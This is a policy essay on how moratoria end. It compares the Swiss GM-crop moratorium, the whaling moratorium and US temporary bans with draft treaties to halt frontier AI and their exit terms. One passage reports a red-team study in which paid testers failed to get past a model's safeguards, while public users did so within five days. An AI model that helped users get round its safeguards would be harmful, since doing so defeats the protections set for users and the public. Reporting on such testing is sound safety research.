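Commission members reconsidered the moratorium in July 1990 and decided under intense pressure not to lift it, according to India Environment Portal's *Wailing hoarse* (1992). In 1992 the Commission's own scientists suggested that minke whales in the Antarctic and North Atlantic were numerous enough to sustain some hunting. The Commission refused to allow it, according to EBSCO's *Norway Resumes Whaling in Defiance of International Ban*.

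The scientists also spent more than eight years developing a cautious method of calculating safe catches, called the Revised Management Procedure. The Commission accepted the method but did not use it to set commercial catch limits. Its members agreed they first needed an inspection and observation scheme to make sure whalers kept to the limits.

There was a serious reason to ask for one, because the Soviet Union had failed to report more than 100,000 whales it killed in the decades after the Second World War, and other governments had relied on its false figures.

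The International Whaling Commission's *The 'moratorium'* describes the negotiations that followed. A working group started in 1994, and its members and their successors argued over how many international observers to put on ships, how to track the ships, whether to keep DNA records of every whale killed, and who would pay. In 2004 the Commission's chair proposed a package under which the zero catch limit would have expired on a set date. For an initial period, perhaps five years, commercial whaling would have been legal only in national waters. Some governments objected to linking agreement on inspections to lifting the moratorium.

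Japan put its own version to a vote in 2005. It needed 39 votes but received 23, with 29 against and 5 abstentions. In 2006 the working group confirmed that the talks were at an impasse and recommended no further joint work.

Opponents of whaling could already vote against lifting the moratorium. The new condition also let them prevent whaling by refusing to agree on the inspection scheme that had to come first. A country that considered all commercial whaling wrong had no reason to help finish the scheme.

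Supporters of whaling have since sought smaller changes. In 2026 Antigua and Barbuda proposed a resolution on the "sustainable use" of whales, which set out a path towards commercial hunting. Mongabay's *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (2026) reports that Grenada, which had not co-sponsored the resolution, withdrew it on the last day of the meeting. Humane Society International reported that an earlier proposal from Antigua and Barbuda was also withdrawn.

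### Getting out of a rule you cannot change

Countries that wanted to hunt whales commercially found three ways to do so without winning a vote.

Norway was not bound by the moratorium because it had objected to it. Under the convention, a government that objects to a new limit within a set period, initially 90 days, is exempt from that limit. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union all objected to the moratorium, according to the University of Oregon's *Amendments To The Schedule To The International Convention*. Peru withdrew its objection in 1983. Japan withdrew its own in stages by 1988, after the United States threatened its access to American fishing grounds. Norway kept its objection and resumed commercial hunting in 1993, starting with 157 minke whales, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group. In the International Whaling Commission's *Resolution 1998-1*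 (1998), members called on Norway to stop, as they had in each of the three previous years, but they could not compel it to.

Iceland had not objected in time, so the moratorium bound it. According to the Animal Welfare Institute, Iceland still killed an average of 90 whales a year until 1990 under scientific research permits, which the convention lets each government issue to its own nationals. Iceland left the Commission in protest in 1992 (introduction to a government statement in Asmundsson 2003, in *Whaling Policy*).

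Iceland rejoined ten years later with a reservation, a declaration that it did not accept one part of the treaty, the moratorium. Members let it in by 19 votes to 18, and the Animal Welfare Institute notes that Iceland cast the decisive vote on its own membership. Sweden, Britain and France were among the governments that formally objected to the reservation, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. Leaving and returning gave Iceland roughly what it could have had by filing an objection in 1982.

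Iceland promised not to allow commercial whaling before 2006, or after that while talks on the inspection scheme were making progress. The talks stalled in 2006, and Iceland resumed commercial whaling that October. Euronews (2026) reported that Icelandic whalers were hunting fin whales again in June 2026. Iceland's parliament may now ban commercial whaling permanently. In September the government, which has a majority there, announced a bill to do so, according to ThePrint.

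Japan ended its obligations under the moratorium by leaving the whaling convention, which, like many arms treaties, has a withdrawal clause. A member can leave on 30 June of any year if it gives notice by 1 January. Japan announced its decision on 26 December 2018, six days before the deadline. According to the Fisheries Agency of Japan, the withdrawal took effect on 30 June 2019 and commercial whaling resumed the next month. Japan could restart so quickly because it had kept ships and crews working under research permits for three decades.

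When Japan left the International Whaling Commission (IWC), it stopped whaling in the Antarctic and limited its commercial hunt to its own waters. The Tokyo Foundation for Policy Research's *Japan Ties Its Own Hands in Withdrawing from the IWC* (2019) argues that Japan should have stayed in the convention, which would have let it continue research whaling in the Southern Ocean while hunting commercially near home. Japan also gave up its vote, which made the moratorium slightly harder for the remaining members to lift.

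These exits have weakened the restriction without ending it. Japan, Norway and Iceland killed more than 44,000 whales, including those taken under research permits, between 1986 and August 2024, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *End Commercial Whaling* (2024). The exits also reduced pressure on the Commission, because a government that can already authorise whaling has less reason to spend years persuading three-quarters of the members to change the rule.

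### Why both defaults led to the same result

The two moratoria differ in almost every rule that governs how they end:

| | GM crops in Switzerland | Commercial whaling |
|---|---|---|
| If nobody acts | The moratorium expires | The zero limit stays |
| Majority needed to keep it | Simple majority in both houses | No vote needed |
| Majority needed to lift it | Simple majority in both houses, if they want to end it early | Three-quarters of votes cast |
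| Exemption for research | Field trials | Permits that each government issues itself |
| A recent or telling vote | 153 to 42 for extension, in the lower house (2025) | 23 to 29 on a proposal that would have lifted it (2005) |

In Switzerland, the end date probably made little difference to the outcome. In 2025, 78% of the National Council members who voted yes or no wanted to keep the moratorium, so the other 22% could not have repealed it if it had had no end date. The end date did force Parliament to debate the subject every few years, but the replacement rules were unfinished each time, and extending the moratorium was the quickest response.

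Expiry alone would not have allowed farmers to grow GM crops commercially, because they would still have needed a permit under the Gene Technology Act. Parliament passed the fourth extension on 18 March 2022, 11 weeks after the previous end date, and no GM crop appears to have reached Swiss farms in the gap.

The whaling moratorium probably lasted because it continued by default. In 2005, 29 countries voted against Japan's proposal and 23 voted for it, so opponents made up 56% of those voting yes or no. If the moratorium had expired that year and renewal had required a three-quarters majority, their votes would not have been enough to renew it. The 23 countries that voted for the proposal could not end the moratorium because that also required three-quarters.

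A legislature or group of states designing an AI moratorium could learn from this that a sunset clause matters most when opinion is divided or renewal requires a large majority. If a comfortable majority supports the moratorium and a simple vote can renew it, an end date may change very little. The Swiss majority was unusually comfortable, though, because few farmers were asking for GM crops, whereas AI companies would be asking from the first day to resume training.

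### Continuing support, or a broken promise?

Defenders of both moratoria see how long they have lasted as a sign that they work. Schweizer Allianz Gentechfrei says that Swiss farming has built a reputation on GM-free products and that the extensions gave time to study open questions. Public opinion seems to support the Swiss moratorium. In a survey by a platform that the seed companies Syngenta and Bayer finance, 79% of respondents favoured extending it, according to VLOG's *Switzerland extends moratorium also for new genetic engineering*. The companies presumably wanted a different answer, which makes the figure more credible.

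The Environmental Investigation Agency credits the whaling moratorium with preventing the extinction of several species. OceanCare's *IWC70* treats the recovery of some populations as proof that the moratorium worked, and says other threats to whales are worsening. On this view, recovery is a reason to keep the moratorium.

Critics cite the same recovery as evidence that the moratorium should have ended. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2018) argued that some stocks were demonstrably abundant and that members had never properly considered changing the limit, although they were legally required to do so by 1990. The 1946 convention supports part of this complaint, since it requires catch rules to be based on scientific findings and includes the orderly development of the whaling industry among its purposes.

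AIHK, the Aargau chamber of commerce, made a similar complaint when it opposed the fourth extension of the Swiss moratorium, saying it would only postpone an overdue debate about new breeding methods. The government's record partly supports this complaint. In 2009 the government said that the conditions for growing GM crops had to be settled by November 2013, and in 2025 it asked for five more years to prepare rules for the newer techniques.

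The critics' case is stronger for whaling. Swiss voters had asked for five years without GM crops, and each extension was a new decision by an elected parliament that could have refused. In 1982 the whaling commission promised to assess the stocks and "consider" other limits, and most of its members later declined to act on what their own scientists told them. But it had not promised to adopt other limits, so even a thorough review could have left the limit at zero. The Commission's history lists disagreement over whether whaling was acceptable among the reasons for the 1982 decision. Some members had probably never wanted the suspension to be temporary, and calling it a moratorium let them vote with others who did.

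## Draft treaties to halt frontier AI and their exit terms

In 1982 members of the International Whaling Commission suspended commercial whaling without agreeing on what would end the suspension. Researchers who draft treaties to halt frontier AI, the most capable models of the day, can try to specify in advance what would end a halt. No government has adopted any of their drafts, so the evidence on how such a halt would end comes from the drafts' wording and from how states have left earlier treaties.

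### Raising the limit in steps

Most of the drafts rely on a training compute limit, which the parties could loosen gradually. Under the procedure that *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes, the parties raise the limit each time they meet a relaxation condition. Once the limit is higher than any developer can afford to reach, the agreement has ended in practice.

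The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California, proposed a limit of 10^24 operations in a draft published in November 2025. If a treaty started with that limit, the parties could raise it to 10^25, test the models developers then trained, and decide a year later whether to go to 10^26. If the tests went badly, they could stay at 10^25. Returning to 10^24 would achieve less, because developers would already have the larger models.

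A fixed computing limit also loosens as algorithms improve, without any decision by the parties. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the MIRI draft, cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year. After three years at that rate, 10^24 operations would produce a model that takes 2.7 × 10^25 today. Leaving the limit alone would therefore have about the same effect as raising it tenfold every two years. To hold ability constant, the parties would have to cut the limit by two-thirds each year or, as the MIRI draft does, restrict research on algorithms.

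*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed other proposals and found compute limits between 10^21 and 10^25 operations. One treaty proposal has the parties meet at least once a year to review the limit, and a study of compute thresholds suggests revising them as often as every couple of months. The drafters mainly expected to lower the limits, since algorithms keep improving, but the parties could use the same procedure to raise them.

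### No earlier treaty to copy

Finke looked for a model in treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, missile defence, the climate and the ozone layer. None set out criteria that would end the whole treaty once the parties met them. Some had an end date and all offered states a way out, but none provided, for example, that the limits would fall away once the danger had passed. These are the terms of six of them:

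| Treaty | Intended duration | Notice a state had to give | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922), on warships | At least until the end of 1936 | Two years, with no reason needed | Japan gave notice in 1934, which ended the treaty for everyone |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968), on nuclear weapons | 25 years, until its members made it permanent in 1995 | Three months | North Korea announced its withdrawal in 1993 and again in 2003 |
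| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Unlimited | Six months | The United States left in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Unlimited | Three months | Nobody has left |
| New START (2010), on long-range nuclear weapons | Ten years, plus an extension of up to five | Three months | The parties extended it in 2021, and it expired in February 2026 |
| Paris Agreement (2015), on the climate | No end date | One year, after the first three years | The United States has left twice |

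The Non-Proliferation Treaty and New START both had time limits, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty became permanent and New START lapsed. The Washington Naval Treaty's exit terms would be the riskiest for an AI agreement to copy, because a single government could end the limits for all the others by giving notice.

### What a good condition would look like

Since no treaty supplies a ready-made condition, Finke proposes four desiderata for judging new ones:

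- **Accuracy:** the condition tracks whether the danger has really fallen, even when companies spend heavily on satisfying its wording.
- **Verifiability:** the parties can tell whether they have met it.
- **Preservation of sovereignty:** a government keeps a plausible way out if its view of the risks changes.
- **Precedent:** earlier treaties have used something similar with success.

Exit terms that accurately track the danger are often hard to verify. One proposal that Scholefield and colleagues review would prohibit the riskiest development "until adequate safety and control mechanisms become available". That condition addresses the danger directly, but governments could argue for years about what is adequate. A fixed end date is easy to check, but it can arrive without AI having become safer.

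Finke rates seven approaches:

| Approach | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relaxation condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A set end date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Letting a state leave in exceptional circumstances | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| A period without harmful incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| One worldwide project to develop AI | Medium | High | Low | Low |
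| Enough progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Leaving the conditions for later | Not applicable | Not applicable | High | Medium |

These are one researcher's judgements, and they are not entirely consistent. The precedent for having no condition is rated low in the paper's text but medium in its table. Finke would give accuracy the most weight, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. This ranking assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. Less frightened governments would care more about keeping their freedom to leave.

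Progress in preparedness is the only criterion rated high for accuracy. Preparedness covers safety research as well as society's ability to cope with cyberattacks, job losses and other effects of AI. The parties could ask a council of experts whether preparedness was sufficient, but a government might reject the council's verdict if it worried mostly about unemployment and the council mostly about extinction.

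A treaty could instead set a narrower technical test, such as whether paid testers can get past a model's safeguards. In an experiment Finke cites, testers spent about 3,000 hours on one system and none got harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the developer opened the system to the public, several people got past its safeguards within five days. A treaty that relied on the first result would have relaxed its limit too early.

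Counting harmful incidents would be simpler, but someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause incidents deliberately, and having few incidents while models are restricted is weak evidence about unrestricted ones.

### Five years, and a possible deadlock

Finke concludes that states should first impose a five-year compute limit and choose the conditions for relaxing it later. During those five years, a new organisation would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. The parties would have to agree to them. If they did not, they could either extend the agreement by two years or end it.

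The idea adapts the 1985 convention on the ozone layer, whose members committed to research and agreed on binding limits two years later in the Montreal Protocol. Finke wants binding limits from the start because AI develops much faster than ozone depletion did.

Suppose that in year five the United States finds the proposed conditions too strict and wants the limit to end, while China finds them too lax and wants to extend the limit. The recommendation does not specify what happens then, but it begins "The agreement should end after 5 years", so the natural reading is that the agreement lapses. On that reading, a government that wanted to resume training would only have to reject the conditions and then the extension.

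In Finke's scenario, the 33 parties are China and the members of NATO. If an extension needed all of them to agree, and each independently had a 95% chance of agreeing, the chance of an extension would be 0.95^33, or about 18%. The real odds would probably be better because allies consult one another. Finke suggests that a chosen subset of the parties could decide whether to move to the next phase, but this would help only if the United States and China did not both have a veto.

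The treaty could also keep the limit in force during a deadlock, but then China in this example could preserve it indefinitely by rejecting every condition. A deadlock could instead raise the limit by one step, say from 10^24 to 10^25 operations, so that neither government would get everything it wanted by refusing to agree.

A state could leave Finke's agreement on four months' notice if extraordinary events justified it. Finke bases this period on the fastest-built frontier data centre, which took about four months to build. If a country outside the agreement started building one, members would have time to leave and stay ahead. The notice period is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier study. If no outsider could develop frontier AI, Finke would omit the withdrawal clause.

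### MIRI's draft: unlimited duration and a costly exit

The MIRI draft has no end date, and a deadlock would leave its limit in place. Scher and colleagues expect the halt might last decades. They accept that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but nobody knows how hard it is to make a superintelligence reliably pursue the goals people intend, so they would rather have an agreement that leaders can shorten than one that expires too early.

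They suggest several conditions for lifting it:

- a field of alignment research that has solved such problems successfully for years
- an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous AI
- a cautious, globally monitored AI development project

World leaders might add conditions on unemployment or the concentration of power. All of this is in the report that accompanies the draft, but the treaty articles contain no termination condition, so no government would be obliged to lift any restrictions if scientists met every item on the list.

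An Executive Council has the power to loosen the limit, and its members are "initially and perhaps ultimately" the United States and China, according to MIRI's *Summary*. A technical body proposes changes, and either member can veto them. The body's director-general can change the limit immediately when delay would endanger security, but the change expires after 30 days unless the Council approves it. The Council can also amend the treaty by consensus alone. Other parties attend a review conference every three years but cannot vote there to change the limit. The United States and China could therefore end the halt in a day over everyone else's objections, provided they both agreed.

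A companion version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, was published alongside *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It spreads this power more widely, to a council of 15 governments that can change the limit by majority vote. If only the minimum of ten members attend, six votes could be enough. But amending the treaty's main articles requires that no party object. If a majority raised the limit so far that it no longer restricted anyone, the losing side could argue that the change amounted to an amendment.

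Both versions let a state leave on 12 months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. During those months it would have to give up or disable its chipmaking equipment and every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Unlike Japan when it left the whaling convention, it would then lack the equipment to resume what it had stopped. The remaining members could still use sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military force against it if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence.

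Scher and colleagues want withdrawal to be difficult because one country's departure could set off a race. They acknowledge that a determined government might leave anyway and accept the consequences. They mention a stronger deterrent, switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's chips. Using one would make the halt much harder to reverse, because the owner would have to replace the chips. Otherwise the draft keeps resumption fairly practical. Existing chips could keep running existing models, whereas rebuilding a dismantled chip industry might take a decade or more.

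### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

Scholefield and colleagues propose pausing individual models instead of everything above a limit. AI safety institutes, mostly government bodies that test models, would audit any model above a compute threshold during training. If they found an unacceptable risk, the state concerned would have to pause that model's development. The institutes would also revise the threshold.

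Such a pause could end much as the US order against Claude Fable 5 did. The developer would add a safeguard, the testers would accept it, and nobody would need to amend the treaty. But a developer could not count on this if the institutes disagreed, because the proposal is unclear about whether an undecided institute should let development continue. It requires the institutes to "be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which suggests that development should stop until they are, but it orders a pause only if they "determine" that the risk is unacceptable, which suggests that development can continue until they do.

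The proposed provisions include neither a duration nor a withdrawal clause. A government that wanted to leave would have to rely on the general law of treaties.

### When a state can leave

The main rules are in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969). The United States never ratified it but treats much of it as binding custom. Three of its articles matter most here:

- **Article 54** lets a treaty end, or a party leave, as the treaty itself provides, or at any time if all parties consent.
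- **Article 56** covers treaties with no provision on ending or leaving. A party cannot withdraw unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right. It must then give at least 12 months' notice.
- **Article 62** lets a party invoke a fundamental change of circumstances, but only under narrow conditions.

States cannot make an AI treaty legally irreversible, because Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets the parties end any treaty if they all agree, even one they called permanent. It is much harder for one state to leave on its own if the treaty has no withdrawal clause. In 1997 North Korea tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no such clause, and the UN Secretary-General took the view that it could do so only if every other party agreed. A government leaving the Conditional AI Safety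 Treaty could argue that it has an implied right to withdraw because arms-control treaties normally allow withdrawal.

Article 62 would probably not help an AI power that wanted to resume training. It applies only when a change was unforeseen by the parties, removes an essential basis of their consent, and radically transforms what they still have to do. Finke thinks the most likely case is an outsider gaining a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members have. But drafters are already discussing that possibility, so a government could hardly call it unforeseen. Its obligation to stay below the compute limit would also be unchanged, although complying would be more burdensome.

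Most arms-control treaties avoid these arguments by letting each state decide for itself whether extraordinary events justify leaving. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted American and Soviet missile defences, had such a clause, although its duration was unlimited. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave Russia six months' notice, arguing that the treaty hindered defence against terrorists and hostile states. Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, called this a mistake but did not contest the right to leave. Thirty-two members of the House of Representatives sued because Congress had not approved the withdrawal, but a federal court dismissed the case. The treaty ended in June 2002 after 30 years, and work began on missile silos in Alaska within days.

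North Korea's exit from the Non-Proliferation Treaty was messier. It gave three months' notice in March 1993 and suspended it one day before the period ended. In January 2003 it revived the notice and declared that only one day remained. Many governments, including the United States, still do not accept the withdrawal as valid. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006, and the UN Security Council responded with sanctions that did not stop the programme.

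The two cases suggest that a withdrawal clause mainly helps governments that want to leave openly and keep their reputation. Disputing North Korea's exit gave other countries a legal argument for treating its weapons as a violation, but no way to remove them. The MIRI draft is meant to address this by requiring a state to surrender its chips before it leaves, though inspectors would still need that state's cooperation or a government willing to use force.

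### Should a ban be permanent?

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence that is "not lifted before" two conditions are met. Scher and colleagues report that tens of thousands of people signed it, and that the conditions are wide agreement among scientists that the work will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". The statement does not name anyone to judge whether the conditions are met. Because they are minimum requirements, a government could keep the ban even after both were met.

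Some people want a halt to be permanent. Finke cites the physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the institute, for the view that people should never develop certain levels of AI, and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act has no lifting condition. But those who propose a treaty without an end date do not necessarily want a permanent halt. Yudkowsky and Soares propose such a treaty, yet *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) points out that they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay.

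The philosopher Nick Bostrom worries that leaders could present a pause as brief and then find that it "calcifies into a de facto permaban". He adds that they might extend it indefinitely without formally making it permanent. Something like this has happened with GM crops in Switzerland.

He thinks a permanent ban would be very costly because superintelligence might cure ageing. In his simplest model, people alive today have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it. If launching it immediately has a probability *x* of killing everyone, launching increases average life expectancy when:

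(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, or *x* < about 97%

Bostrom compares launching AI now with never launching it. When he also allows for waiting while safety improves, the best delay in most cases is less than ten years, and sometimes zero. It is longer if the initial risk is very high and safety improves slowly. His model can therefore support a pause of several years.

The calculation counts only people who already exist. Anyone who also cares about future generations has more reason to wait, since extinction would prevent all future lives, while a delay would prevent a much smaller share of them. In *full speed ahead*, Häggström reads the paper as mostly favouring a rush towards superintelligence and finds that position "abhorrent". But a reader can reject the 97% figure and still share the concern that a temporary ban might never end.

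wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, gives an economic reason for that concern. Heavy investment drives much of AI's current progress, the post argues, and investors are easily frightened. A pause would probably lead to an "AI winter", after which it would be difficult to raise the money again. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, considers the risk of a very long halt low, because people are unlikely to forget about a technology that could do them so much good. She also thinks that failing to stop dangerous AI would be far worse than stopping AI for too long.

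Grace's argument is more convincing about demand than about law, because people can keep wanting a technology while a minority of governments, or a single one, blocks the vote that would allow it. But the US withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty shows how quickly a great power can leave, and the United States and China would both be hard to hold to an AI treaty against their will. A smaller country that had surrendered its chips would have much more reason to fear that the treaty would be permanent.

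Supporters of a long halt fear that governments will lift it before anyone has solved alignment. A fixed term increases that risk because it expires whether or not research has succeeded. Finke adds that companies could lobby against renewal as the end date approached. Even an agreement with no end date could end too soon. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders who suspected a secret project elsewhere might have to choose between continuing the halt and building superintelligence themselves.

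### Would a halt store up progress?

Another objection is that a halt would make AI progress more sudden when it ended. Bostrom argues that chips and algorithms would keep improving during the halt, and that developers would then use these improvements all at once. The resulting jump could be riskier than steady progress, partly because people would have had no chance to get used to intermediate systems. Researchers call a store of unused chips or ideas an overhang.

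Suppose all training of new models stops for five years, algorithms improve threefold a year, and developers can afford ten times as much computing at the end as at the start. The first large run afterwards would have the effect of about 2,400 times as much computing as the last one before the halt:

3^5 × 10 = 2,430

Without a halt, the same gain would have come at a little under fivefold a year. A halt would compress the change into a much shorter period, but it would not make AI more advanced at the end of the five years.

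Lifting a compute limit would cause a smaller jump in AI capabilities than lifting a complete halt, because developers would already have been able to use new algorithms in the smaller models they were allowed to train. But they would still have unused computing power. If the limit were 10^24 operations and developers could afford 10^27 when it ended, the largest training run could grow a thousandfold at once. Raising the limit tenfold at a time would split that increase into three steps, with time to test models after each.

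The MIRI draft would also limit what accumulates during a halt by restricting research on more capable AI methods and more efficient AI chips, although factories could keep making chips under monitoring. If wolajacy is right that a pause would bring an AI winter, investment would fall and companies would build fewer data centres, leaving less computing power to use when the halt ended. A halt could therefore cause a severe investment slump or a large build-up of chips, but it is unlikely to cause both.

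Safety research could also accumulate. Bostrom himself assumes in his timing model that the risk of catastrophe falls while people wait. It is uncertain how far it would fall if researchers had no access to larger models, and Finke proposes using the first five years partly to find out how the restrictions affect safety research.

The objection is strongest when a halt ends abruptly. If the parties to Finke's agreement deadlocked in year five, the limit could disappear on a date companies had known from the beginning, and Finke warns that developers who expected this could prepare for it. They could order chips and design training runs in advance. Keeping the limit in place until the parties agreed on the first increase would prevent this abrupt end, but it would prolong the halt if they never agreed.

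In a more extreme case, a halt lasts until ordinary computers can train or run dangerous models, and governments can no longer enforce it. Scher and colleagues also fear this, which is one reason they would restrict research. Their draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100 chips unmonitored. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, inspectors would have to lower that threshold to less than one chip within three years to maintain the same assurance, since 16 ÷ 27 is about 0.6. This estimate is based on past progress, and faster progress would leave them less time.

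## Criminal offences and time-limited moratoria compared

A treaty to halt frontier AI would still rely on national laws to enforce it. A legislature writing such a law would have to decide whether breaking it is a crime and whether the law expires. People often run these decisions together, as if the choice were between a permanent criminal ban and a mild temporary moratorium. But a law can send offenders to prison and still have an end date, and a law without criminal penalties can last indefinitely:

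| | No end date | End date |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal penalties | The proposed Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | The US assault weapons ban of 1994; the temporary US ban on fentanyl-related substances of 2018 |
| No criminal penalties | The Senate bill on AI data centres | The evaluation programme proposed in S. 2938 |

Of the two American bans that combined criminal penalties with an end date, Congress let the assault weapons ban lapse after ten years and made the fentanyl ban permanent after extending it ten times.

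### The assault weapons ban

In May 1994 the House of Representatives voted 216 to 214 to ban semiautomatic assault weapons, as the Los Angeles Times' *Standing Up Against Madness* recorded. A semiautomatic gun reloads itself but fires one round per trigger pull. Bill Clinton signed the final law on 13 September 1994. It made it a crime to manufacture, transfer or possess named models, or guns with a combination of listed features such as a folding stock and a bayonet mount. It also restricted magazines holding more than ten rounds. Offenders faced up to five years in prison, and the ban would expire after ten years unless Congress renewed it.

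Opponents tried to repeal the ban before it expired, and in March 1996 the House voted 239 to 173 in favour of repeal, according to the Roanoke Times' *House Blasts Gun Ban Repeal Called Trade-Off for NRA's $3.5 Million* (1996). The repeal did not advance beyond the House. Clinton threatened a veto, and Dianne Feinstein, the senator who had written the ban, promised "the mother of all filibusters", according to the Christian Science Monitor's *House Assault on Weapons Ban* (1996).

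Eight years later, the ban's supporters had a majority in one chamber but could not get an extension enacted. On 2 March 2004 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to extend the ban for another decade, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In the End, Even NRA Opposed Bill*. Senators had added the extension to a bill protecting the gun industry from lawsuits, which was the National Rifle Association's top priority for the year. With the extension included, the association urged senators to reject the bill, and they voted it down 90 to 8, according to HeraldNet's *Backers kill gun lawsuit bill* (2004).

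President George W. Bush had said he supported extending the assault weapons ban, but he did not press Congress to do it. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in the Congressional Record (2004) that Senate leaders would not hold another vote and that House leaders refused to act at all. Bill Frist, the Senate majority leader, said the public was content to let the ban expire, "so it will expire" (Los Angeles Times, *Congress to Let Assault Weapons Ban Expire*).

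The default outcome prevailed both times. The ban stayed in force in 1996 despite a House majority for ending it, and it expired in 2004 even though the Senate had just voted to extend it. Without an end date, it would probably have survived that year, because the same Senate was unlikely to repeal it.

Sales resumed easily after the 1994 federal ban on semiautomatic assault weapons expired in 2004. Civilians could now buy even guns that manufacturers had marked for police or government use only, although import controls and state bans remained, according to the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives' *Semiautomatic Assault Weapon (SAW) Ban* (2004). The law had let people keep and sell the weapons they already owned, which numbered more than 1.5 million, and manufacturers had kept selling modified versions without the listed features throughout the ban, according to the Congressional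 Research Service's *Semiautomatic Assault Weapons Ban*.

Restoring the ban has been much harder. The House passed a new one in July 2022 by 217 votes to 213, but the Senate did not pass it.

### The ban on fentanyl-related substances

Fentanyl is a powerful synthetic opioid that doctors use to treat pain. A chemist can slightly alter the molecule to make a related drug that the government's list of controlled substances does not name. In February 2018 the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) used an emergency power to ban a class of these variants, defined by their chemical structure. It put them in Schedule I, the strictest category of US drug law, where even a first conviction for dealing can bring 20 years in prison.

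The emergency power allows a two-year ban, which can be extended by a year in some circumstances. To make the ban permanent, the DEA, acting on its own, would have had to weigh evidence on the drugs' effects and potential for abuse. The class contains thousands of chemicals, and the effects of many are unknown. The Congressional Research Service's *An Expiration Date for Temporary Control of Fentanyl Analogues* suggests that this may be why the agency did not try.

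Congress therefore extended the temporary ban ten times, by an average of less than seven months, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Class-Wide Scheduling of Fentanyl-Related Substances (FRS)* (2025). It passed the first extension on the day the order was due to end in February 2020. At the end of 2024, with the ban about to lapse again, the Drug Enforcement Administration (2024) issued a separate order to keep seven of the substances illegal whatever Congress did. The U.S. Congress' *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (2025) made the class ban permanent on 16 July 2025, eleven weeks before the last extension would have expired.

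Prosecutors had hardly used the class ban. Official reviews found that federal courts sentenced two people for trafficking in these substances in the 2019 fiscal year and one in 2020, compared with 895 and 1,023 for fentanyl itself. Later figures do not separate these substances from other fentanyl variants. In a December fact sheet, the Drug Enforcement Administration (2024) counted 38 new substances that met the definition, most of them from isolated reports, and took this as proof that banning the class worked. The agency may be right, because chemists have less reason to design a new variant that is already illegal. But there would also be few reports if dealers found ordinary fentanyl easier to get.

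The permanent law makes research easier. A scientist already registered to study Schedule I or II drugs can start certain government-funded or approved projects 30 days after notifying the government. But unlike rival bills, the law has no quick procedure for legalising a substance that turns out to be harmless, as the Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025) points out.

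### Why Congress kept one and not the other

Evidence that the bans worked probably does not explain the difference, because it was weak for both. Congress ordered a study of the assault weapons ban on a timetable that left researchers with only one year of crime data from after the ban took effect. They reported in 1997 that criminals had used the banned guns in too few murders to detect any effect reliably. A follow-up in 2004 suggested that criminals' growing use of other guns with large magazines might have cancelled out any benefit. For the fentanyl ban, there were too few cases to show much about whether it worked.

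Organised demand is a better explanation. Millions of Americans owned guns or wanted to buy them, and the National Rifle Association could punish a member of Congress who voted for renewal. Nobody lobbied for the right to sell untested opioids. Some groups worried about long sentences and obstacles to research, but they mostly wanted changes to the ban. The permanent law's leading sponsors were two Republicans and a Democrat, according to *Grassley-Led HALT Fentanyl Act Becomes Law*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office.

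The law that would apply after each ban expired also mattered. *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* models the renewal of temporary laws and concludes that it depends on the underlying permanent policy and on whether certain key legislators find that policy acceptable. In 2004, Republican leaders were comfortable with the pre-1994 gun laws. But few members of Congress wanted prosecutors to go back to the 1986 law that would have applied if the fentanyl ban had lapsed, which requires them to persuade each jury that a drug is similar enough to a banned one.

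Supporters of the fentanyl ban also put several of its extensions into spending bills that Congress had to pass to keep the government running, whereas the gun extension was in a bill that its sponsors were willing to defeat.

Senator Charles Schumer, who had led the fight for the assault weapons ban in the House, told the Senate that there was little fuss about the ban's expiry because crime had fallen, so people felt less need to act. Whether or not the ban contributed to that fall, an AI moratorium could lose support in a similar way if it prevented disasters and voters concluded that the danger had been exaggerated.

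An AI training ban would be closer to the gun case in one respect, because rich and well-organised companies would want it to end. But if nothing else restricted the training of dangerous models, worried legislators would have a strong reason to renew the ban. More of them could accept a lapse if a working system of licences and safety tests were ready to replace it.

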